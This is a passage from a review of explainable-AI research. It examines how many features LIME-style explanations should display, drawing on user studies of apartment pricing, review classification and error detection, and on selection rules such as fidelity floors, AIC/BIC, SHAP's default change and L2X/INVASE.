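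In one task in the same paper, a short explanation did leave out useful information. Participants had to decide whether a doctor had used glow, now a forbidden measurement, to diagnose an alien. The doctor's decisions depended on many measurements, and glow often had only a small weight. The faithful explanation included almost all of the measurements the doctor used, while the sparse one kept only the two largest weights and showed zero for the rest.

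The table compares the explanations in the two tasks. An error means that the explanation's own weighted sum gives the wrong diagnosis.

| Task | Weights, faithful | Weights, sparse | Errors, faithful | Errors, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the diagnosis | 3.9 | 2 | 7% | 4% |
| Detect the forbidden measurement | 9.5 | 2 | 5% | 45% |

The study's clearest result was that the faithful explanation worked best for detecting use of the forbidden measurement. It beat each of the other three kinds (p < 0.01) across all participants, not only the top half. Nine people said they just checked whether the weight for glow was zero, which works well if the explanation shows all the weights. One participant with the sparse explanation complained that it "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples".

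People understandably couldn't find a small weight after the researchers had removed it. A bank could have the same problem if it used a six-feature explanation to check whether gender affected a loan decision, because gender wouldn't appear if it ranked seventh. Readers also need to know whether a missing feature had no effect or ranked too low to be shown.

A third task asked participants whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall if one measurement changed. Here the most useful explanation was neither the sparse one nor the most locally accurate one. The score was a sum of terms, one for each measurement, such as

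$$5\sin(20x)+20x$$

The first part of this term adds small, rapid waves to the second part, a steady upward trend. The term's slope at a single point ranges from −80 to +120, so a locally faithful weight may be negative despite the upward trend. In the sample question, core temperature falls by 15. If the formula uses the same units, this lowers the trend by 300, while the waves can change the score by at most 10. An explanation that gave the trend, with the same weights for every alien, was therefore better for predicting the score.

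Across all participants, this constant explanation was significantly better than the sparse one (p < 0.01) but not the others. Among the top half of participants, it was better than all the others. Two-weight explanations had a further disadvantage, since they usually gave no weight to the measurement that changed. LIME users face a similar problem if they use its weights to predict the effect of a change that takes the input well outside the neighbourhood. Showing more features won't help in that case, because the weights don't describe the model's behaviour in that range.

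In the exit survey, participants who saw the faithful explanation tended to agree that it narrowed down the measurements they had to look at, even though it had the most or nearly the most weights. The researchers suspect that participants took the question to be about usefulness in general. Asking readers whether an explanation feels short may therefore be a poor way to judge whether it is the right length.

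### How much accuracy can an explanation lose?

A feature cap could still be worthwhile if people don't notice a small loss of fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct an explanation was while keeping its size and appearance the same. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines with a highlighted region and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. The correct answer depended on whether a particular stretch, covering 15% of the line, contained an added peak or valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlighting to find the right stretch.

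For one group, the researchers centred the highlighting on the correct stretch. For the others, they shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then classified 20 more without feedback but with the highlighting still visible. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used.

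| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. The study didn't rule out a substantial loss at 85%, so it doesn't establish that people can tolerate a 15% error.

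Average accuracy did not drop meaningfully further between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues see the overall pattern as a possible threshold. But accuracy at 70% was already so close to 50% that it had little room to fall, so the flat part of the curve may only show that most people were guessing by then.

Even perfect highlighting (100% overlap) helped only some people. One group had high accuracy and another scored near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what to do.

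These percentages can't be used as targets for R², which measures the error of a surrogate's predictions rather than the position of a highlighted region. The mistakes also differ, because a feature cap leaves out features that matter, while the shifted highlighting directed people to parts of the line that didn't. Still, the study suggests that equal improvements in a fidelity score may not improve people's predictions equally. Going from six features to seven might make no difference to readers' predictions even if R² rises, but only an experiment that varies the number of features could show that.

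### Predicting without the explanation

In the experiments so far, people could consult the explanation while answering. This tests whether they can use it for the case in front of them. An explanation might also teach people how a model works in general, so that they can predict its output on new inputs without consulting an explanation.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found no sign that explanations helped people predict what a model would do, even when the model was simple. They trained a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a neural network for text, to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting the fakes, so participants couldn't predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

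The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group. They guessed the model's answer for each review before seeing any explanation, then edited the review to make the model less confident in that answer. For 20 training reviews, most groups saw highlighting that showed how much each word contributed and updated as they edited. The 10 test reviews, mixed in among the training ones, had no highlighting.

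For the linear model, participants who had seen the exact word weights predicted its answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had seen no explanation. For BERT, the figures were 56.4% with LIME and 57.1% without. Neither difference was significant, but the confidence intervals do not rule out a gain of five to seven points.

Low fidelity can't explain why people learned so little about the linear model, because the weights they saw were exact. LIME's surrogates are also linear, so making a surrogate match the black-box model more closely wouldn't by itself solve the problem. People probably struggled because a prediction depends on many small weights, and twenty reviews are too few to learn them.

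The editing task gave somewhat better results. On the test reviews, people who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for the control group. The paper's text describes this difference as significant, but the confidence interval in its table just includes zero. LIME didn't help people edit reviews to lower BERT's confidence.

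The most effective aid was a longer list. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT across thousands of reviews, then gave participants its 20 strongest words for each class, along with highlighting based on its weights. On the test reviews, these participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the control group, and changed its answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4%. A list of 40 words exceeds any estimate of working memory, but it was the same for every review, so participants could keep using what they learned from it. The list still didn't help them predict BERT's answers, which they got right 55.7% of the time. People can learn which words push a model toward each class without being able to tell how all the words in a review will add up.

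Arora and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal (2020), in which none of five explanation methods clearly helped people predict a text classifier's answers. Participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then had to predict without them, and said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. Relying on memory in this way is closer to Miller's experiments, and a shorter explanation might help. Arora and colleagues mixed test reviews in with the training ones, which should have reduced the strain on memory, but the explanations still didn't improve predictions.

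Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ran a similar test with 30 people and film reviews. Participants saw 40 reviews with highlighted words and then predicted a classifier's answers on 20 without highlights. Average accuracy was 68% with words chosen by LIME, 69% with words chosen by the network's attention weights and 75% with random words. None of these differences was significant, so the result doesn't show that random words are better, and any benefit would be hard to detect with only about ten people per group.

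Most of the same paper is about machine "students", models trained to imitate another model with the help of its explanations. Researchers can use them to test different explanation lengths on many more examples than a person could study. Attention weights were the best source of explanations whether students received the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of words. In another test, Pruthi and colleagues gave students either the top 10% of words by attention or the attention weights for all the words. The full set improved accuracy by 0.9 percentage points with 500 training examples and by 0.1 with 2,000. The words left off the short list added little even for a learner without human memory limits, though attention weights may be concentrated on fewer words than LIME's.

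### Fuller explanations and mental models

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) did a qualitative study of what people come to believe about a recommender system. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (everything in it is true of the system) from its completeness (it covers everything the system does). According to Narayanan and colleagues, the main result was that completeness was important for building accurate mental models.

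A feature cap makes an explanation less complete, so this finding counts against very short explanations when the aim is to teach someone how a system works. It doesn't imply that LIME should show every feature, because an explanation can also be more complete by covering more kinds of information, such as where the data come from and how the system combines them. A seventh or eighth word weight doesn't add a new kind of information. Nofshin and colleagues cite the same study for a different point, that good mental models may require explanations that are both faithful and simple. Both readings are compatible with showing a short list of features for each prediction, along with a fuller description of the model that people need to read only once.

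## Do shorter explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Someone who can predict a model's output perfectly may still fail to notice when that output is wrong. Noticing the error requires knowledge that isn't in the model, for example that one-bedroom apartments rarely have three bathrooms. An explanation may help by pointing to a clue, but it may also distract from a clue already visible in the input.

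*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on this question, with 3,800 people in total. The final version, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, appeared in 2021.

### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, along with a price predicted by a linear model. The researchers varied two things about the model: whether it used two features or eight, and whether its coefficients were visible or hidden. The two-feature model was

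$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added a coefficient for each of the other six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between groups came from how the model looked. Everyone saw all eight facts, even if their model used only two.

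The first experiment divided 1,250 participants among the four groups with a model and a fifth group without one, about 250 in each. After practicing on ten apartments with the real prices, participants in the groups with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and both models priced them far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. This was the exception, since the eight-feature model's price was about $90,000 lower. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million.

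People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001). But on the ten ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw an eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden (p = 0.5). The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Following the model more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates were more accurate on average than the participants'.

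For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The paper's variance tables imply an average difference of about $37,000, which is small next to a prediction of $1.5 million. The researchers counted a mistake as corrected if a participant's estimate moved well away from the model's, whether or not the participant understood what had gone wrong.

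The results for the two-bathroom apartment are harder to interpret. Visible coefficients had no significant effect on how far people's estimates were from the model's price (p = 0.24), yet the paper reports that they made the estimates less accurate (p < 0.001). An estimate between the true price and the model's price can't get further from one without getting closer to the other, so both results can hold only if many estimates fell outside that range. People without a model came closer to the true price than people with one.

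A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices divided by ten to bring them near the US median. The results were similar, and participants again corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see the coefficients (p < 0.001).

### Visible coefficients or more features?

People corrected the model's mistakes less when they were shown its coefficients, but the effect of showing eight features instead of two is less clear. These results are therefore not evidence that long explanations hide mistakes.

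The table shows how much each factor changed the average gap between people's estimates and the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. The dollar amounts are calculated from the paper's variance tables, treating the groups as equal in size.

| Experiment | Visible or hidden coefficients | Two or eight features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37,000 (p = 0.003) | $13,000 (p = 0.29) |
| 2, with prices a tenth as high | $6,700 (p < 0.001) | $3,200 (p = 0.045) |
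| 3, with people's own estimates first | $3,000 (p = 0.84) | $43,000 (p = 0.001) |

The number of features had no detectable effect in the first experiment, a borderline effect in the second and a clear one in the third. These tests don't show which version led people to correct the model more, and either direction is plausible. People might distrust the two-feature model because they can see six facts it ignores, or the eight-feature model because it gives a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which looks like an error. The data and code are public in Foroughp's GitHub repository, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, so anyone could check the direction.

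Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the number of features did not seem to strongly affect error detection, and they used only the two-feature model in their last experiment. Their conclusion is fair for the first experiment but too strong for the third.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw eight coefficients were worse than the other three groups at guessing the model's predictions in both of the first two experiments (p < 0.001). Their own estimates were also further from the model's (p = 0.018 and 0.012) and less accurate (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001). They departed from the model most where following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but the same pattern appeared in two separate samples.

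### Estimating first, and flagging unusual cases

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how much people moved towards the model with the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

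Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's predicted price. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.4. People moved their estimates about as far towards the model's prediction when it had two visible coefficients as when it had eight hidden ones (p = 0.2).

This time, showing the coefficients did not detectably reduce how much people corrected the model's prediction for either unusual apartment (p = 0.34 and 0.85). Making an estimate first may have led people to notice the odd layout before the coefficients could distract them. But this experiment also had only three practice apartments and didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, so the change in order may not be the only cause.

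Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the difference from the earlier experiments. One was that people looking at the coefficients had too much information to notice the strange layout. The other was that a number already on the screen influenced people's own estimates. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's guess at the model's prediction. People who could see the coefficients could work out that the model would predict a very high price, and their own estimates may have stayed close to it. People who couldn't see them tended to guess too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would take the odd layout into account.

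The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and half of them saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The two such apartments were the three-bathroom apartment from before and one with the same number of rooms in only 350 square feet, for which the model predicted a price of $1.14 million.

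The table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price when they could see the coefficients. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported tests.

| Apartment | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 0.37 (p < 0.001) | 0.00 (p = 0.996) |
| 350 square feet | 0.35 (p < 0.001) | 0.16 (p = 0.10) |

The warning also made people depart further from the inflated prices overall (p < 0.001 for both apartments). According to the paper, it eliminated the harm from visible coefficients. This is convincing for the larger apartment, where a rough test of the difference between the two columns gives a p-value of about 0.01. The same test gives about 0.18 for the smaller apartment, so the warning may have removed only part of the harm there, or none.

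People still corrected the model less when they could see its coefficients, even without being asked to guess its price, so the guessing can't be the whole explanation. Overload remains possible, but these participants saw only two coefficients and one constant. If that is enough to overload someone, cutting a LIME explanation from ten features to six is unlikely to help.

Alternatively, people may find a price more justified when they can see how it adds up. A warning would help in that case too, so the fourth experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers say only that their results are consistent with overload, and they didn't measure where people directed their attention. They suggest flagging unusual inputs, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

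### Fewer features at no cost

We can learn little from these experiments about the tradeoff that LIME users face, because the shorter explanation was just as accurate as the longer one. Each explanation showed its model's actual coefficients, so there was no surrogate that could be inaccurate. Even a two-feature summary of the eight-feature model would have been close, since the other six features changed the three-bathroom apartment's price by only about $40,000. A surrogate limited to a few features usually leaves out more than that, and its weights are estimates.

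The coefficients were also the same for every apartment, so people could learn them. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with two visible coefficients gave first estimates closer to the model's price than the other groups did, probably because they had started to apply $350,000 per bathroom themselves. LIME fits new weights for each input, so readers can apply less of what they learn from one case to the next.

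The participants were members of the public working on one type of problem, and an expert might use the same coefficients differently. The researchers, for example, saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, and designed their test cases accordingly. Visible coefficients helped the researchers find this weakness, even though they made it harder for participants pricing one apartment after another to correct the model's mistakes.

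### LIME's tests with people

Ribeiro and colleagues got more encouraging results in three tests with people. Their participants had to detect that a model was flawed in general rather than correct a single prediction.

In the first test, online workers chose between two classifiers for the "Christianity" and "atheism" newsgroup posts. One had learned from the original posts, including their misleading header words. The other had learned from posts with many such words removed. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts, with 94.0% accuracy against 88.6%, but lower on web pages about the two subjects, with 57.3% against 69.0%.

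Each worker saw explanations for six posts, with at most six words per explanation. The experiment compared two ways of choosing the words and two ways of choosing the posts, with 100 workers for each combination. Workers were good at picking the better classifier with all four combinations, and did best with LIME's words and a set of posts chosen to cover many important words without repetition.

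In the second test, workers tried to improve the original classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Each worker saw ten explanations with ten words in each. The researchers retrained the classifier without the deleted words and passed it to new workers, for three rounds in total. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. When the posts were chosen for coverage, workers had deleted an average of 200 words by the end. They could have seen at most 300 different words over the three rounds, so they deleted at least two-thirds of the words they saw.

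Retraining partly makes up for a short list, because deleting the top words lets others appear in the next round. Someone who sees only one explanation doesn't get this benefit.

For the third test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

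| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change for such a small group. However, no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

None of these tests varied the number of features within a task. The 2020 study of feature attribution mentioned in the first section did, and found no evidence that the number of features affected which model people chose.

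### Where the clue is

Explanations exposed flaws in the newsgroup and wolf experiments but made mistakes harder to correct in the apartment experiments, possibly because of where the clue was. For the newsgroup posts and the wolves, the clue was in the explanation, since "Posting" or a patch of snow is obviously a bad reason for the answer. In the apartment experiments, every feature in the explanation was sensible. The clue was the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which people could see without any explanation, and the coefficients may have distracted them from it.

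*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found a similar distinction when it asked people to think aloud while deciding whether to accept an AI's predictions. Some rejected a prediction because they already had a strong view of the right answer, others because the explanation relied on features that made no sense to them, and others because they noticed signs that the prediction was unreliable. Only the second reason depends directly on which features an explanation lists. Explanations based on similar examples helped people make better decisions than feature-based ones did, partly because they interfered less with people's own judgement.

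A longer list of features can help when the sign of a mistake is a suspicious feature, because the list is more likely to include it. When the sign is in the input, a shorter list might be less distracting, but the apartment experiments don't show this. People who saw two coefficients and no warning still stayed too close to the inflated price.

### Flaws that a short list leaves out

The flaws in LIME's tests were large enough to appear in short explanations. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A less common artefact could affect many predictions without ranking in the top six features.

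In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy. The simulated user removed the untrustworthy features that appeared in the explanation, recalculated the surrogate's prediction, and distrusted the model's prediction if the surrogate's changed. An untrustworthy feature missing from the explanation could not affect this decision, however much it affected the model. They used K = 10 throughout. In another simulation, they varied how many explanations the user saw, but not how long each one was.

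Someone checking a model for a general flaw can look at more explanations or at longer ones. If a suspicious word makes the list in a share q of explanations, the chance of seeing it at least once in B randomly chosen explanations is

$$1-(1-q)^B$$

Suppose the word ranks in the top six for 10% of inputs and in the top twelve for 25%. Someone who reads six explanations has a 47% chance of seeing it if each lists six words, and an 82% chance if each lists twelve. With six-word lists, they would need about 17 explanations to reach 82%, which means reading 102 words instead of 72. With other numbers, the shorter lists could require less reading. A person checking only one prediction, such as their own loan refusal, can't make up for a short list by reading other people's explanations.

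Some flaws come from what the model ignores. The two-feature apartment model doesn't use the number of bedrooms, so it can't detect a strange layout. A reader who knows that the list of features is complete can spot the missing one. The reader can't do this with a capped list, because it also omits features that the model does use, such as the forbidden measurement in the Sim2Real experiment and the five late payments in the credit example.

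*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) compared explanations that stopped at an AI's mistake with explanations that showed it. People solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes went through a wall. For 16 participants, the explanation stopped there. For another 15, it continued and highlighted the crossing in blue, and this group was less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. The sample was small and the explanations differed in highlighting as well as completeness, but the result fits the idea that an explanation helps most when the error is easy to see in it.

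### Choosing words for their relevance

Another way to shorten a list is to keep the features that seem relevant to the reader instead of those with the largest weights. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with LIME explanations of film reviews in *Selective Explanations*. Participants judged whether 20 reviews were positive or negative, helped by a classifier that misclassified half of them. One group saw LIME's original highlighting. The other two saw the same highlighting with some words greyed out, because a small model trained on each person's input predicted that person would find them irrelevant.

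In this first experiment, with 118 people, selection had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or on over-reliance (p = 0.06), the share of the classifier's wrong answers that people accepted. Over-reliance tended to be higher among people who had written down important words themselves. They had supplied only about 11 words each, mostly positive, whereas people who marked LIME's highlighted words as relevant or irrelevant had approved about 52.

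Both groups shown selected words said they found the AI more useful than the control group did, and they tended to feel that they understood it better, but they didn't make better decisions. Most of the mistakes were on two of the 20 reviews that everyone saw, so the experiment was a poor test of accuracy. The paper reports less over-reliance with selected explanations, but that claim has to rest on its second experiment, in which 161 people saw words selected using other people's input.

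The classifier labelled one positive review negative, and LIME highlighted irrelevant words such as "this" and "to" as negative evidence. People were more likely to accept the wrong label when these words stayed highlighted than when the display greyed them out, even though a careful reader might have taken the highlighting as a reason to reject the prediction.

Filtering out irrelevant features would be risky when looking for flaws in a model. "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, and snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, so the filter would hide the features that revealed those classifiers' flaws. Lai and colleagues recognise that human-like explanations may not suit error detection, because people rarely explain things to expose their own mistakes. Greying words out instead of deleting them keeps the evidence available.

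### Recent studies of reliance

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether explanations make people rely on AI appropriately, but they mostly vary something other than the number of features.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasively a language model wrote its explanations. Across 6,400 trials, the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with a prediction alone (p = 0.03). The most persuasive version didn't increase reliance further.

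Longer explanations may also persuade people just by being longer. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on its answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) asked people to make their own choice first, as in the third apartment experiment, and then showed them the AI's suggestion with a text explanation, a figure or highlighting. People spent the most time on the text and were most likely to abandon their first choice after reading it. No format helped them much in deciding when to switch. Text differs from highlighting in more than length, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of length.

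*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compares increasingly detailed explanations in a breast cancer task and warns that too much detail can increase mental effort. But reducing that effort doesn't necessarily help doctors notice more errors.

Two studies from April 2026 come closer to varying the number of features. *CoAX* (2026) did so with simulated users and measured how well they understood a model. As the number of attributes rose, their understanding got worse without an explanation but improved with one that gave each attribute's contribution. The simulation therefore doesn't support hiding contributions to prevent overload, although simulated users may not get distracted the way people do.

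In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimated house prices with an AI's help, and their errors tended to be larger in trials where they could not see three of the ten features. The study hid facts about the house itself, but capping the number of features in an explanation doesn't require that. In the apartment experiments, even people with a two-feature model could see the number of bedrooms. An interface that shows only the features in a short explanation would hide the other features.

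## How can the number of features be chosen?

Any rule for choosing K, the number of features shown, keeps something the same for every input and lets the rest vary. LIME normally fixes K itself, so fidelity varies. Other rules fix the fidelity, the evidence required to include a feature, or the task readers must do.

| Rule | What it holds fixed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant K | The length of the list | Only the number itself |
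| Fidelity floor | The lowest acceptable fidelity | An all-feature fit and a fit at each K |
| Bend in the curve | The definition of a bend | The whole curve of R² against K |
| Information criterion or cross-validation | The statistical case for adding a feature | A count of copies, or copies held back for testing |
| Tests with readers | The task and its score | Participants for every length |

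### The same length or the same fidelity

A constant K is easy to design for, and readers always know how long the list will be. A fidelity floor instead takes the shortest list that keeps a chosen share ρ of the all-feature R²:

$$K_\rho(x)=\min\{K:\ R^2_K\ge\rho\,R^2_{\text{all}}\}$$

Suppose a credit model gives two applicants the same refusal probability of 0.80, which is a base of 0.10 plus ten feature weights that add up to 0.70. Applicant A's weights are 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and seven of 0.02. Applicant B's are 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, four of 0.07 and three of 0.05. If the sampler switches each feature on or off independently with equal probability, a list of features has the same share of R² as it has of the total squared weight.

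| Applicant | Constant K = 3 | Floor of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A | High debt 0.30, short credit history 0.20, low savings 0.06 (98% of R²) | High debt 0.30, short credit history 0.20 (95%) |
| B | Low savings 0.10, high debt 0.09, short time in job 0.08 (47%) | The same three, plus short credit history, recent move, large loan and irregular income at 0.07 each (85%) |

With a constant K, both applicants see three reasons, but B's three account for only 0.27 of the 0.70. The floor removes a minor reason from A's list and gives B seven reasons, which account for 0.55. B can also see from the longer list that the decision had no main cause.

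Some users may prefer an absolute minimum, such as an R² of 0.80. If the model is too curved around the input, as in the wine example, a rule that adds features until it reaches the minimum will list every feature and still fall short. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the estimated fidelity to choose a different kind of surrogate.

A relative floor can always be reached, but a bad explanation can pass it. If the R² with all features is only 0.25, a list with an R² of 0.20 meets the 80% floor. Readers therefore need to see the list's R² as well as its share of the all-feature R². A list can also pass either kind of floor while omitting an important group of features, such as the five late payments.

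The *lime package* returns the R² for one K at a time, so a user can set a minimum R² with a short loop over K. The loop should use one selection method throughout, because the automatic switch between methods at seven features can make R² fall as K rises.

### Looking for a bend

One can also plot R² against K and stop where the curve flattens, instead of setting a minimum R². This works well by eye when a few features dominate. Automating it requires a definition of where the curve bends, and reasonable definitions give different values of K.

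One definition picks the K after which the gain from adding a feature drops most sharply. Another draws a straight line from the start of the curve to its end and picks the K at which the curve is farthest above it. With d features, the second rule maximises

$$\frac{R^2_K}{R^2_{\text{all}}}-\frac{K}{d}$$

For applicant A, the sharpest-drop rule gives one feature and the straight-line rule gives two. For B they give seven and three.

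With independent features of equal variance, the straight-line rule keeps the features whose squared weight is above average. Irrelevant features lower that average, so if the bank added ninety columns that had no effect on either decision, the rule would choose three features for A instead of two, and ten for B instead of three. When all the weights are equal, the curve is a straight line and has no bend.

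### Information criteria and cross-validation

Statisticians often choose the size of a regression model with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both reward a better fit and charge for each feature. For least squares on n equally weighted copies, leaving out constants, they are

$$\text{AIC}(K)=n\ln(1-R^2_K)+2K$$

$$\text{BIC}(K)=n\ln(1-R^2_K)+K\ln n$$

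The number of features, K, can be chosen to minimize AIC or BIC. Adding a feature lowers AIC if it removes more than about 2/n of the remaining squared error, where n is the number of perturbed copies of the input, and lowers BIC if it removes more than about ln(n)/n. With LIME's 5,000 copies, those thresholds are only 0.04% and 0.17%.

These criteria suit a fixed dataset, where n is the number of observations collected. For example, GitVerse's *plot lasso model selection*, a reproduction of a scikit-learn tutorial, adds 14 random columns to a dataset and uses AIC and BIC to set the Lasso penalty. In LIME, n is the number of perturbed copies, and a user can generate as many as they like. Each extra copy counts as more evidence, so weaker features pass the test as n grows.

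Cross-validation has the same problem. It fits the surrogate on some of the copies, measures its error on the rest, and picks the K or Lasso penalty with the lowest error. With more copies, the surrogate can estimate small weights accurately enough for them to improve its predictions, so cross-validation tends to keep more features.

Suppose an input has 200 independent features of equal variance, with weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a surrogate that uses all 200 has an R² of 0.80. The table shows the K each method would choose. The AIC and BIC columns assume that each measured R² equals its long-run value, and the last column uses the earlier approximation for error on fresh copies.

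| Copies | AIC | BIC | Lowest error on fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23 | 12 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 77 | 36 | 108 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 105 | 200 |

The black-box model, the input and the reader are the same in every row. The list of 12 features has an R² of 0.76 and the list of 77 has an R² of 0.80, so a reader would go through 65 more features for an improvement of 0.03 (before rounding). In practice, AIC's lists would be even longer, because features also improve the measured fit by chance.

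Under BIC, K stops growing if all the remaining features have exactly no effect, which is rare in a large model. For the two loan applicants, whose predictions are exact sums of ten effects, AIC and BIC would select all ten features, because only the full list removes all the error. Cross-validating a Lasso penalty tends to produce long lists partly because a strong penalty shrinks the important weights. Cross-validation therefore selects a weaker penalty, which also keeps features that hardly matter.

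LIME's kernel weights also make the sample size n ambiguous. Its 5,000 perturbed copies of a long text have a total weight of about 2,500, and neither number is clearly the right one to use.

AIC and BIC can still help filter out features whose apparent effects may be due to chance, especially when each run of the model takes a lot of compute. But they don't indicate whether an effect is large enough to be worth reading about.

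### KernelSHAP's change of default

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running a weighted linear regression on altered copies of an input, used to select features with AIC. According to the documentation for SHAP, the Python library that contains it, the old "auto" setting applied AIC when the copies covered less than 20% of the possible combinations of present and absent features, and otherwise did no feature selection. By default, the library makes 2,048 copies plus two per feature. That covers 25% of the 8,192 combinations for 13 features and 13% of the 16,384 for 14, so with the default number of copies, AIC came into use at 14 features.

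Since SHAP version 0.47.0, the default has been "num_features(10)", which selects ten features. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the developers announced the planned change in January 2019 and released version 0.47.0 in March 2025. The notes for that version don't mention the new default. According to a warning preserved in a tutorial from Contextual AI, another explanation library, the change was due in version 0.29, which came out in May 2019.

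The new setting stops the list from growing with the number of copies, but it has the usual weakness of a constant K. A user with a twelve-column table used to get up to twelve non-zero values and now gets at most ten. Since the values must add up to the same total, the ten selected features absorb whatever the other two contributed. Anyone comparing results across the update should set this option by hand.

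### From a fixed budget to a price per feature

Under AIC, the penalty for each feature, averaged over the n perturbed copies, becomes negligible as n grows. A user can avoid this by fixing the penalty per copy instead. Among neural-network methods, L2X selects a fixed number of features, while the later INVASE penalizes each selected feature, so the number can vary between inputs.

In both methods, one network, the selector, looks at an input and chooses some of its features. A second network, the predictor, sees only those features and tries to reproduce the answer. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which selects k features for every input:

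$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(y\mid x_S)\bigr]\quad\text{with}\quad |S|\le k$$

The paper describes the choice of k, the number of features, as "best left in the hands of the user", although it allows for tuning. Its experiments used ten words for film reviews that averaged 231 words, and for over 90% of reviews the original classifier gave the same answer from those ten words alone as from the full review. For handwritten digits, they used four patches out of 49. In tests on artificial data, the researchers set k to the number of features that mattered, which users of a real model don't know.

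A year later, Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, called the fixed size a key limitation of existing methods. INVASE can select a different number of features for each input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, set out the two objectives side by side. Leaving out a term that only steadies the training, INVASE's is

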